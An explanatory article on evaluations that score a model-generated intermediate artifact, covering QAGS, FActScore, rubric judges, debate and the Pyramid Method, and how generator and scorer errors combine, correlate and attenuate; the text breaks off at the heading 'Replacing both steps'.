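# Evaluations that score a model-generated intermediate artifact

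## What a two-step evaluation is and how it is checked

A two-step evaluation measures the quality of a text, an answer or an AI system's behaviour. One model first produces working material, such as a list of questions or factual claims, and then a second model, a rule or a person uses that material to assign a score. The design is common because AI systems produce far more than people can read, so other models now do much of the checking.

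The *tested output* is the text, answer or behaviour being measured. In the first step, a model called the *generator* produces an *intermediate artifact*. The artifact can be a question, a claim, a rubric (a list of criteria), a rationale (a written justification), a highlighted passage or the transcript of a debate. In the second step, the *scorer* turns the artifact into a score or a verdict, such as "supported" or "unsupported". A scorer is usually called a *judge* if it is a person or a large language model (LLM) giving a verdict. The same model can be both generator and scorer.

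*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of LLM judges, represents a judge as a function, R = J(C), that takes a candidate C and returns a result R. A two-step evaluation adds the artifact, a, as a second argument, giving R = J(C, a). In some designs, the scorer receives the artifact but not the candidate it is scoring.

### One summary, four designs

Suppose a newspaper reports that the council of Harwick, an invented town, voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs until March, after an engineer found corrosion in two supports. A model writes a summary that gets only the month wrong: "Harwick's council will close the Mill Street bridge for repairs until May, after an engineer found corrosion in two supports."

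QAGS, a metric from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020), can catch the error by asking questions. A generator writes questions from the summary, which here might be "Who will close the bridge?", "Which bridge will close?", "What did the engineer find?" and "Until when will the bridge stay closed?" A question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the article alone and once from the summary alone, and a rule scores each pair of answers by how many words they share. Three pairs match and the fourth pairs "March" with "May", so the average score is 0.75.

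Claim extraction gives the same score by a different method. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and computes the share that a trusted source supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025) calls the two steps atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation. The Harwick summary yields perhaps four claims: the council will close the Mill Street bridge, the closure is for repairs, the closure lasts until May, and an engineer found corrosion in two supports. The scorer, which doesn't need the summary itself, checks each claim against the article and rejects the third, so the score is 3/4.

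The generator writes the rubric from the user's request. Suppose the user asked for one sentence that would help people who drive over the bridge. The generator might then write four yes/no criteria: the summary names the bridge, gives the right reopening date, gives the reason, and keeps to one sentence. The scorer receives the criteria, the summary and the article, and should answer "no" to the second criterion because the summary gives the wrong month. If the generator had left out the date criterion, that error would not have lowered the summary's score. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of judge, describes the same order in current pipelines, which first derive the rubric from the instruction and then verify the responses against it.

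In a debate, the artifact is the transcript of two models arguing before a judge. One argues that the summary is accurate and the other that it contains an error. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Debates differ in what else the judge can read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) distinguishes a setting where the debaters are simply stronger models than the judge from one where they can read a text that the judge cannot. In the second setting, the judge of the Harwick summary learns about March only if a debater mentions it.

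### Why evaluators add a step

A direct judge could read the article and the summary and give a mark out of ten, but a single mark has to cover too much. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information in an average ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported with unsupported ones, so even one verdict per sentence often covers both true and false claims. *Prosa* (2026), a rubric-based benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, similarly argues that a judge giving an overall score must fold many dimensions into one number, which hides the reasoning and requires a strong judge. Small questions also help locate errors, since a developer who sees a score of 0.75 with "March/May" attached knows what to fix. Wang and colleagues count this among the advantages of QAGS.

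Human annotation is also expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography and estimated that annotating 6,500 would cost $26,000. Their automated version came within 2% of the human scores.

Debate has a different purpose, which is to help a judge who knows less than the system under test. Carro and colleagues found that it helped people. Non-experts picked the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after it. In a baseline called consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Results were mixed for LLM judges weaker than the debaters, and some got worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic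 asserts. The extra step therefore helps only under some conditions, and it introduces errors that can combine with the scorer's.

### The Pyramid Method

Two-step evaluation predates the models that now carry it out. Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004) introduced the Pyramid Method, in which people do both steps. At the time, the Document Understanding Conference, a shared competition for summarization systems, compared each summary with one human-written summary. A judge estimated, in steps of 20 percentage points, how much of each unit of meaning the summary being evaluated expressed. Judges repeated their own earlier estimates only 82% of the time.

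Nenkova and Passonneau replaced the estimate with an inventory. Annotators read several human summaries of the same documents and look for pieces of meaning, no longer than a clause, that recur in different words. These are summary content units, and the weight of a unit is the number of summaries that contain it. In a set about the Lockerbie bombing, four summaries mentioned that two Libyans had been accused, which gives that unit a weight of 4, and three placed the indictment in 1991, for a weight of 3. Sorted by weight, the units form a pyramid with a few at the top and many at the bottom. In the second step annotators look for the units in the tested summary. The score is

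P = D / Max

where D is the total weight of the units found and Max is the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach. Take a pyramid with two units of weight 4 and three of weight 3. A summary with three units, of weights 4, 3 and 1, has D = 8. The best possible three units would give 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, so P is 0.73.

This version does not lower a summary's score for containing few units. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) therefore adds another version, which computes Max from the average number of units in the human summaries. If that average is five, Max becomes 17 and the same summary's score falls to 0.47.

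They also treated the two steps as separate sources of error. In the 2004 work, two annotators dividing the same summaries into units had reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was lower for matching, where untrained annotators working under time pressure reached 0.49 to 0.68 on which units a summary contained. Their resulting scores still correlated at 0.76 to 0.92, so people who disagreed about particular units mostly agreed about which summaries were better.

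Nenkova and Passonneau called the building of a pyramid "laborious" and looked forward to automating it. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) attributes later attempts at automation to the method's cost and the expertise it requires. The automated versions were adopted slowly, and *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) observed that mainstream practice still relied on ROUGE, a family of metrics that count overlapping words. The idea of the unit lasted better. Min and colleagues compare their atomic facts to summary content units, although the units come from human reference summaries and the atomic facts come from the output being tested.

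### What counts as an artifact, and where it comes from

Text produced by the system under test is part of the tested output, not an artifact in this sense, even if it records intermediate steps. One example is the trajectory of an agent, which is the record of actions left by a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a model writes a rubric from the task and a scorer applies it to the trajectory, so only the rubric is an artifact. *WeaveBench* (2026), another test for computer-using agents, has a longer chain in which each step uses the output of the one before. Its judge splits the task description into three to eight clauses per deliverable, opens the agent's files and reads its trajectory to mark each clause satisfied, partial or false, and then averages the marks.

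Model-written test items differ from intermediate artifacts because they go to the systems under test, while artifacts go to the scorer. In the search-engine test collection behind *Judging the Judges* (2025), for example, models wrote 31 of the 82 queries, and the systems received them just as they would a human searcher's. A strange query makes the test less representative, whereas a bad artifact can make the scorer misjudge a good output.

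Much of what goes wrong with artifacts depends on what the generator had to work from.

**The tested output.** QAGS questions and FActScore claims are generated from the output being tested, so they can cover only what it contains. The Harwick summary omits the 7 to 2 vote, so no question drawn from it can cover the vote. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model may get a higher FActScore by writing fewer facts. Errors in the output can also carry over into the artifact. This is harmless in a claim, because the scorer tests the claim, but more of a problem in a question such as "Why will the bridge stay closed until May?", which assumes the false month is correct.

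Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, generate questions from a human-written reference summary and try to answer them from the summary being tested. This method penalizes omissions but does not detect false additions on points the reference doesn't cover. They also measured *coverage*, the share of important content that the artifact (here, the set of questions) captures, against Pyramid units. Questions about every simple noun phrase in the reference covered 91% of the units, while questions about named entities alone, such as people and places, covered 57%. One author wrote all 801 questions in this comparison by hand, so the figures reflect the choice of what to ask about, without the effect of any clumsy wording by a model.

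A generator that sees only the task prompt cannot tailor its criteria to a particular answer. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that this tailoring happens when a single model call both writes and applies the rubric, so it separates the two steps. But a generator that sees only the prompt has to guess what a good answer needs. It may invent requirements that nobody stated ("phantom criteria") or miss ones that anyone would take for granted. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a walking tour for elderly visitors, which needs rest breaks whether or not the request mentions them.

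**The judge's own knowledge.** When a judge model writes a reference answer or rationale from memory, there is no source text to check the artifact against, and an error in the judge's knowledge goes into the artifact. Debates are a mixed case because the debaters draw on their own knowledge, the statements they must defend and sometimes a source document.

### How evaluators check an evaluation

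Researchers check an evaluation by running it on material that people have already labelled or rated. The simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of verdicts that match the human label. A judge that picks the human-preferred answer in 80 of 100 pairs has an accuracy of 80%, while random guessing would average 50%.

Accuracy misleads when one label is rare. If 80 of 1,000 summaries contain an error, a judge that passes everything is 92% accurate but finds none of the errors. Reporting sensitivity and specificity as well prevents this problem. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that the judge marks positive, and *specificity* is the share of negative cases that it marks negative. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which break a safety rule. The positive label is "violation".

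| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Clean responses passed, of 917 | 784 | 848 |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge B has the higher accuracy, even though it misses almost half of the violations, while judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, which is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because a judge shrinks the true difference between two systems by a factor of sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If one system breaks the rule 10 percentage points more often than another, judge A will show a gap of about 6 points and judge B about 5. Judge A is therefore better for comparing systems, but judge B may be better for someone who must follow up every alarm, since it raises 69 false alarms and judge A raises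 133.

The choice of positive label is a convention that varies between papers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes "correct" the positive label and considers a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. If 50 of 100 answers are correct, that judge passes 45 correct answers and 15 incorrect ones, so it overstates accuracy as 60%. If 90 are correct, it passes 81 correct answers and 3 incorrect ones, so it understates accuracy as 84%. For rubrics, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) calls it a false positive when the judge marks an unmet criterion as met, typically after overlooking an explicit requirement, and a false negative when the judge marks a met criterion as unmet, typically after adding its own requirement.

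Scores on a scale call for correlation, which researchers compute at two levels. Deutsch and colleagues give the standard definitions, and *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) still uses equivalent ones. For *item-level* correlation, take one input, correlate the metric's scores for all the systems' outputs with the human scores, and average the result over the inputs. For *system-level* correlation, average each system's scores over all the inputs first, and then correlate the averages. The two can come apart completely, as in this invented case with three systems and two articles:

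| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating, both articles | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Metric, first article | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Metric, second article | 4 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Metric, average | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 1 |

The item-level correlation is the mean of 1 and −1, which is 0, while the system-level correlation is 1. Real metrics have smaller gaps of this kind. The question-based metric of Deutsch and colleagues equalled the Pyramid Method at ranking systems, but it was sometimes no better than other metrics at ranking individual summaries. This is probably because mistakes in answering questions average out over dozens of summaries. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites work on conversational systems in which the system ranking was perfect while agreement on single labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

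Averaging removes only the errors that point in different directions. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which a user had already voted. Every judge had low agreement with the votes, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges differed far more in how they ranked the nine systems. Claude Haiku 4.5, with a kappa of 0.27, ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the voters. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 0.22, reversed 6, and GPT-6 Luna, at 0.05, reversed 15. A judge with a low kappa can still be used to choose between two models if its ranking holds, but not to filter single answers.

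The human label can also be wrong. On the pairs where three of these judges each picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have chosen the worse answer. With only one vote per pair, Han and Kim could not tell which.

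## How errors in the two steps combine

A common rule of thumb is that the accuracies of successive steps multiply, so two steps that are each right 90% of the time give the right result 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) applies this rule in an example where three LLM judges check a hospital discharge summary one after another, for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. If each judge errs 15% of the time, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%.

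That calculation suits judges who give three separate verdicts, because each wrong verdict stays wrong. A generator and a scorer together produce one verdict, which can be right even when the generator makes a mistake. In the Harwick summary, the bridge will stay closed until May, but the date in the article is March. If the generator miscopies the summary's claim as "the closure lasts until June", the scorer rejects it. That is still the right verdict on the summary's date, because May is also wrong.

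### The term that multiplication leaves out

The full expression has a second term for such cases:

P(right verdict) = a·s + (1 − a)·l

The chance of a correct verdict is a × s + (1 − a) × l, where a is the chance that the generator produces a good artifact, s is the scorer's accuracy on good artifacts, and l is the chance that the verdict is right despite a bad artifact. If a and s are both 0.9 and l is 0.5, the chance is 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86. Multiplying a by s gives only 0.81 because it assumes that a bad artifact always leads to a wrong verdict.

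*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, has figures for all three quantities. Its construction used LLMs to sort the opinions in human peer reviews into categories and then, where a reviewer and an author disagreed, to decide which opinions were mistaken. PhD students checked the work on 50 papers. The sorting was clean for 89.0% of the review text. The decisions were right 68.6% of the time after clean sorting and 52.6% of the time after faulty sorting. Multiplying the first two figures gives an accuracy of 61.1%. Adding the term for right decisions after faulty sorting gives 66.8%, which is the accuracy the students measured. The two must match because all the figures come from one sample, but the example shows that leaving out this term can lower the estimate by almost six points. Only 16% of the wrong decisions followed faulty sorting. The rest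 were *execution errors*, wrong verdicts that the scorer gives although the artifact was good.

The value of l depends on the kind of mistake the generator makes. If it turns a true assertion into a false claim, a competent scorer will usually reject the claim, and the verdict on the original assertion will be wrong. A scorer that accepts 20% of false claims has an l of 0.2 in these cases. If it is improved to accept only 5%, l falls to 0.05. The improved scorer is still worth having because it catches more of the real errors. Miscopying a false assertion usually does less harm, since most garbled versions of a false claim are also false. So l is an average over different kinds of mistake, and it changes with the mix of true and false material.

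### What independence assumes

The expression holds however the two steps are related, as long as s and l describe how the scorer performs on this generator's artifacts. Evaluators often lack those figures and may instead combine the generator's accuracy on one test with the scorer's accuracy on another, perhaps one that uses claims written by people. This is safe only if the steps are independent, meaning that the generator's success or failure on an item gives no information about how the scorer will do.

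Differences in item difficulty are enough to make the two steps' errors correlated. Suppose each step is right 97.5% of the time on easy items, which make up four fifths of a test, and 60% of the time on hard ones, with independent errors within each group. Each step has an overall accuracy of 90%, but both are right on 0.8 × 0.975² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 83% of the items, instead of the 81% expected if their errors were independent across the whole test. The two steps' errors fall on the same hard items more often, which leaves more items with no error.

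*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of long chains of reasoning, found this pattern in the steps of a single model, whose error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. The study notes that such dependence raises the chance of completing every step without an error. The healthcare review wrongly states that correlation between judges increases the compound error. With its assumed correlation of 0.6, the review's own formula lowers the compound error in the three-judge example from 0.39 to about 0.19.

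Differences in difficulty between papers also make it hard to attribute errors in the second step to the first. In *CoCoReviewBench*, the decisions were entirely right for 48% of the papers and entirely wrong for 18%, while only 12% of the papers had between 40% and 60% of their decisions right. Papers that are confusing to sort are probably also confusing to adjudicate, so the 16-point drop in accuracy after faulty sorting overstates the damage from the sorting itself.

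Errors shared by the generator and the scorer do more harm. If the two are the same model, or models with similar training, the scorer may misread the material in the same way as the generator, and then has little chance of reaching the right verdict on a bad artifact. With a and s at 0.9, a fall in l from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers overall accuracy only from 86% to 82%, but the share of bad artifacts that receive the right verdict falls from one in two to one in ten. Nothing in the results shows the problem, because the two steps agree.

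*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in six fairly small vision-language models that answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

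Larger models have the same weakness, at least on some tasks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests step-by-step checking of difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. All three models compared caught errors more easily in solutions by the weakest of them, Claude Sonnet 4. A stronger generator may therefore raise a and lower l, because its remaining mistakes are harder to notice.

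Choosing a scorer from another model family reduces the overlap in errors. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve and check problems from nine benchmarks. They measured how much more often accepted answers were right than answers overall. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another family, and it shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Shared blind spots may not be the only reason, because 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, two of the newer families, already showed signs of self-checking, which left fewer errors for a second check to find.

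Models from different families still don't make errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make correlated errors, especially when they share a developer or an architecture, but also when they are accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of this overlap may come from the human labels, because every judge looks wrong on the same items when the raters disagree.

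*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) expresses the limit as an inequality. If a share α of claims is invalid, and a share c of those falls into a blind spot common to a family of checkers, checking within that family cannot bring the error below αc. With 10% of claims invalid and 30% of those invisible to the family, at least 3% of all claims will be invalid and undetected. The healthcare scoping review calls this the "shared ignorance problem". A judge whose training data has little on rare diseases cannot penalize errors about them, even when the artifact perfectly copies the tested output's claims. In that case the blind spot lowers s as well as l.

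The first step can make the second harder even when the two share no blind spot. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 errors in a chain of four AI agents that writes financial analyses. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of them at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last, after the agents had used the false figures in calculations and then written them up in polished prose. Checks between the stages left 16.2% of the errors in place, compared with 58.4% for a single check at the end. A scorer's accuracy on a quoted number may therefore poorly predict its accuracy on a rationale that a generator has built around that number.

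### Two texts, one pipeline

The expression above describes single verdicts, but most evaluations report a score for a whole text, where the errors can partly cancel.

Suppose texts A and B each make 100 assertions, of which 80 are true in A and 90 are true in B. A pipeline extracts claims from each text and reports the share that its verifier accepts, as FActScore does. The extractor keeps 90% of the true assertions and 70% of the false ones. It also turns 5% of the true assertions it keeps into false claims, a change of meaning known as *distortion*. The verifier accepts 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones.

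For text A, the extractor keeps 72 true assertions and 14 false ones, which makes 86 claims. Distortion makes 3.6 of the true assertions false, so the verifier receives 68.4 true claims and 17.6 false ones. It accepts 0.95 × 68.4 = 65.0 of the true claims and 0.2 × 17.6 = 3.5 of the false ones. The reported score is 68.5 / 86 = 79.7%.

For text B, the extractor keeps 81 true assertions and 7 false ones, 88 in all. After distortion, 76.95 claims are true and 11.05 are false. The verifier accepts 73.1 of the true claims and 2.2 of the false ones, so the score is 75.3 / 88 = 85.6%.

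| | Text A | Text B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of the assertions | 80.0% | 90.0% | 10.0 |
| True share after omissions | 83.7% | 92.0% | 8.3 |
| True share after distortion | 79.5% | 87.4% | 7.9 |
| Share that the verifier accepts | 79.7% | 85.6% | 5.9 |

Every part of the pipeline made mistakes on text A, but the mistakes nearly cancelled, so the score is almost exactly right. Dropping more false assertions than true ones raised the share of true claims by 3.7 points, and distortion lowered it by 4.2. The verifier then rejected 3.4 true claims and accepted 3.5 false ones. A developer who tested the pipeline only on texts like A would conclude that it worked well.

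Whether the errors cancel depends on how accurate the text is. This pipeline gives the right score to a text that is 79% true, but overrates less accurate texts and underrates more accurate ones. A text that is half true gets 60.1%, and one that is entirely true gets 91.3%. The second score comes from the expression for single verdicts, with a and s both 0.95 and l equal to 0.2.

The extractor compresses the true gap of 10 points to 7.9, and the verifier compresses it further to 5.9. The verifier multiplies the gap by Collot and colleagues' factor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which here is 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75. Text B still scores higher, but showing that the difference is not due to chance takes roughly three times as much data. If the error rates are known, evaluators can undo the compression with a statistical correction.

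Even the ranking is reliable only if the pipeline has the same error rates on both texts. Suppose text B has long, tangled sentences, so the extractor distorts 15% of its true assertions instead of 5%. B's score then drops to 78.7%, which is below the score of the less accurate text.

The rates in the example are plausible. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran several extraction methods on the same biographies. About 3% of the claims from one method went beyond the sentence they came from, compared with 14% from another. The choice of method alone changed the biographies' FActScores, although the whole score is attributed to the model that wrote them. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested several verifiers on about 3,000 human-labeled claims. GPT-4o was 84.3% accurate, and MiniCheck, a much smaller specialized model, was 83.1%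 accurate. The invented verifier in the example would be 89% accurate on the same mix of claims.

### From claims to a verdict on the text

An average is only one way to turn claim verdicts into a result for the text. A publisher who wants no false statements at all might fail a text if any of its claims fails. The errors then behave very differently. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent, a flawless text with ten claims passes only if all ten verdicts are right. The chance of a false alarm is

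1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

so the rule flags 40% of flawless texts. With twenty claims it flags 64%. To hold false alarms to 5% of ten-claim texts, the verifier could wrongly reject only about one true claim in 200.

Relaxing the rule has a price. Suppose the verifier still accepts 20% of false claims, and a text fails only if at least two of its ten claims fail:

| | Fail if any claim fails | Fail if two or more fail |
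|---|---|---|
| Flawless texts flagged | 40% | 9% |
| Texts with one false claim flagged | 87% | 31% |

The two-claim rule removes most of the false alarms, but it also misses more than two thirds of the texts with a single error. Averaging avoids this tradeoff by not giving a pass or fail. The expected score is 95% for the flawless text and 87.5% for the text with one false claim, and the evaluator has to interpret the difference.

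The scoring rule also determines how much the extractor's errors matter. If the extractor distorts one claim in ten, an average score drops by about a tenth, but the text will usually fail under the strict rule. If the extractor instead omits the only false claim, a flawed text can pass the strict rule.

Whether correlated errors help or hurt also depends on the rule. If the verifier's false alarms cluster in a few difficult texts, the strict rule flags fewer than 40% of flawless texts. In the extreme case, where the verifier wrongly rejects either all of a text's claims or none, the rule flags 5% of them. Correlation makes a majority vote less accurate. Three independent judges who each err 15% of the time reach a wrong majority 6.1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.6, this rises to 11.4% by the healthcare review's formula, so the vote loses more than half of its advantage over a single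 judge.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Averaging over more verdicts reduces *random error*, which varies in direction from one verdict to the next, but not *systematic error*, which goes in the same direction each time. Suppose a judge's marks out of ten have a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge also gives long answers half a point too much. The random error in one system's average has a standard deviation of 0.1 over 100 long answers and 0.01 over 10,000, but the average is still half a point too high in both cases. This doesn't affect the ranking if all the systems write long answers. If only one does, it gains half a point on the others, and a larger test makes this false advantage look more certain.

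Repeating only the scoring step of a two-step evaluation reduces the scorer's random error but not the generator's. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with a variance of 1. Averaging five scores of the same artifact gives a variance of 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, while averaging five runs of both steps, with a new artifact each time, gives 2/5 = 0.4. Repeated scores of one artifact can therefore look stable even though they all contain the same generator error, which is random across artifacts but acts like a systematic error for that one.

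Averaging over different judges helps less than their number suggests, because part of their error is common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. They found a ρ of 0.206 among ten judges (five open-weight models with two prompts each), so the ten carry about as much independent information as 3.5. By the same formula, an unlimited number of such judges would never count for more than 1/0.206, or 4.9. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Those three count as 1.4 judges.

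Treating the votes as independent can change a result. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, one system was significantly better under a test that counted every vote separately, but not under a test that allowed for shared errors. However, the effective number measures only independence, so a group with a higher number isn't necessarily more accurate. A mixed group of eleven strong and weak models counted as 3.8 judges, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models counted as 1.4 judges, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time.

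Researchers in language processing faced this problem long before LLMs. Their systems typically tagged the words of a sentence, then parsed its grammar, then worked out who did what to whom, and each stage received only the previous stage's best output. Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, treated the whole chain as a Bayesian network, in which the probabilities of each stage's outputs depend on the outputs of earlier stages. They drew many samples from each stage, passed them all on, and looked for the most likely final output. This improved results on two tasks, labelling the roles in a sentence and deciding whether one text implies another. Roth and Yih (2004) identified names and the relations between them in separate steps, then used linear programming to choose a consistent combination of outputs, so that, for example, only a person could be "born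 in" a place.

The equivalent in evaluation is to generate several artifacts, score each one and average the results. This works when the model's mistakes differ from sample to sample, but when the model has misunderstood something, the samples tend to repeat the mistake, as most of the second attempts did in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

### Why noisy scores correlate poorly

Random error also lowers the correlation between a metric and human ratings, even if the metric measures exactly the right thing. Statisticians call this *attenuation*, and Charles Spearman gave the formula in 1904:

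r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

Here r(true) is the correlation between the metric scores and the human ratings if both were free of error. R₁ is the reliability of the metric, and R₂ is the reliability of the human ratings. Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the texts.

Errors in both steps lower the metric's reliability. Suppose the real differences between texts have a variance of 1, and the generator and the scorer each add a random error with a variance of 0.25. The metric's reliability is then 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.8, a metric whose true correlation with them is 1 will show an observed correlation of only √(0.67 × 0.8) = 0.73. A developer who sees 0.73 cannot tell from that number alone whether the metric measures the wrong thing or measures the right thing with noise.

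The formula helps explain why Deutsch and colleagues' question-based metric ranked systems better than it ranked single summaries. Averaging over 50 summaries divides the error variance by 50, from 0.5 to 0.01. Systems' averages also differ less than individual texts do, so the real variance shrinks too. If the variance between systems is 0.1, a tenth of that between texts, the metric's reliability rises from 0.67 to 0.1 / 0.11 = 0.91.

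Compression does not affect correlation, because correlation does not depend on the scale of the scores. If a metric shrank every gap between systems to 59% of its true size and made no other error, its correlation with the true scores would still be 1. Its users would rank the systems correctly but underestimate the differences between them.

The attenuation formula also assumes that errors in the metric are unrelated to errors in the human ratings. If the human raters and the LLM judge both give extra credit for length, their errors are correlated, which can raise the observed correlation above the value the formula predicts. Dividing by √(R₁ × R₂) would then overestimate the true correlation, sometimes giving a value above 1.

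## Performance with a perfect artifact and performance without one

A *substitution test* can help a developer find which step of a pipeline to repair, which a correlation of 0.73 does not show. The developer replaces one step with a human or perfect version, keeps the rest fixed, and measures performance again. The result is easy to mistake for the performance of the unmodified pipeline, so the two figures need separate names.

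*Realized performance* is the performance of the whole pipeline when the components that will run in use do every step. The *oracle ceiling* is its measured performance when an *oracle artifact* replaces the generated one. An oracle artifact is one that someone made with resources the deployed pipeline lacks, such as expert labour or knowledge of the right verdict. If M is the measure, such as accuracy or correlation with human ratings, then

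realized performance = M(generated artifacts, scorer)

oracle ceiling = M(oracle artifacts, scorer)

with the same scorer, test items and M in both lines.

For single verdicts, the expression a·s + (1 − a)·l gives the difference between the two. A perfect generator makes a equal to 1, so the ceiling is s, and the gap is

s − [a·s + (1 − a)·l] = (1 − a)(s − l)

If accuracy is 90% with a correct artifact and 50% with a faulty one, a generator that fails on one item in ten lowers accuracy from the 90% ceiling to 86%. In CoCoReviewBench, sorting was faulty for 11% of the text and accuracy was 16 points lower there, so perfect sorting would probably raise overall accuracy by at most 1.8 points (0.11 × 16).

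"Ceiling" is a little too strong a term for this figure, which is specific to one scorer, one test set and one source of oracle artifacts. A better scorer can raise it, and a generator can beat it if its artifacts happen to work better with the scorer than the expert's do.

### What each kind of oracle can show

The most natural oracle is an expert who does the generator's job by hand without knowing the right verdict. For a question-based metric, the expert reads the text and writes the questions. If the scores improve, better generation is worth working on. If they don't, better generation could still help, because experts write for people, and the best questions for a particular question-answering model may be ones no person would write.

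A more powerful oracle chooses the artifact knowing the right verdict. Someone who knows that the Harwick summary has the wrong month can ask just the question "Until when will the bridge stay closed?" Success shows that a useful question exists and that the scorer can use it, but not that a generator without the label could find that question. Selecting the artifact this way can also produce success by chance. Suppose a scorer guesses at random between two verdicts, and the evaluator tries five questions on each summary and keeps one that leads to the right verdict, if any does. The measured accuracy will be about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵).

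Evaluators can also keep the generated artifact and make the second step as good as possible, usually by having people do it. The result is not strictly an oracle ceiling, though papers often call it an upper bound. It measures how much of the relevant information remains in the artifact, but not how much of it a real scorer can use. The people must work from the same inputs as the scorer, or they will repair the artifact without noticing. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a handbook for engineers, gives the example of a badly cropped photograph of a Siamese cat. A skilled person might still recognize the breed, which leaves it unclear whether the cropping or the breed classifier is at fault.

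A two-step system can do worse than a person who reads everything, even if both steps are perfect. Ng concludes that if each component does as well as a human with the same inputs, but the whole system does much worse than a human, the design is flawed and some necessary information never reaches the last step. His example is a self-driving car whose route planner receives the positions of cars and pedestrians but not the lane markings. Questions generated from the Harwick summary have the same defect, since none of them can cover the missing vote.

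### Replacing both steps

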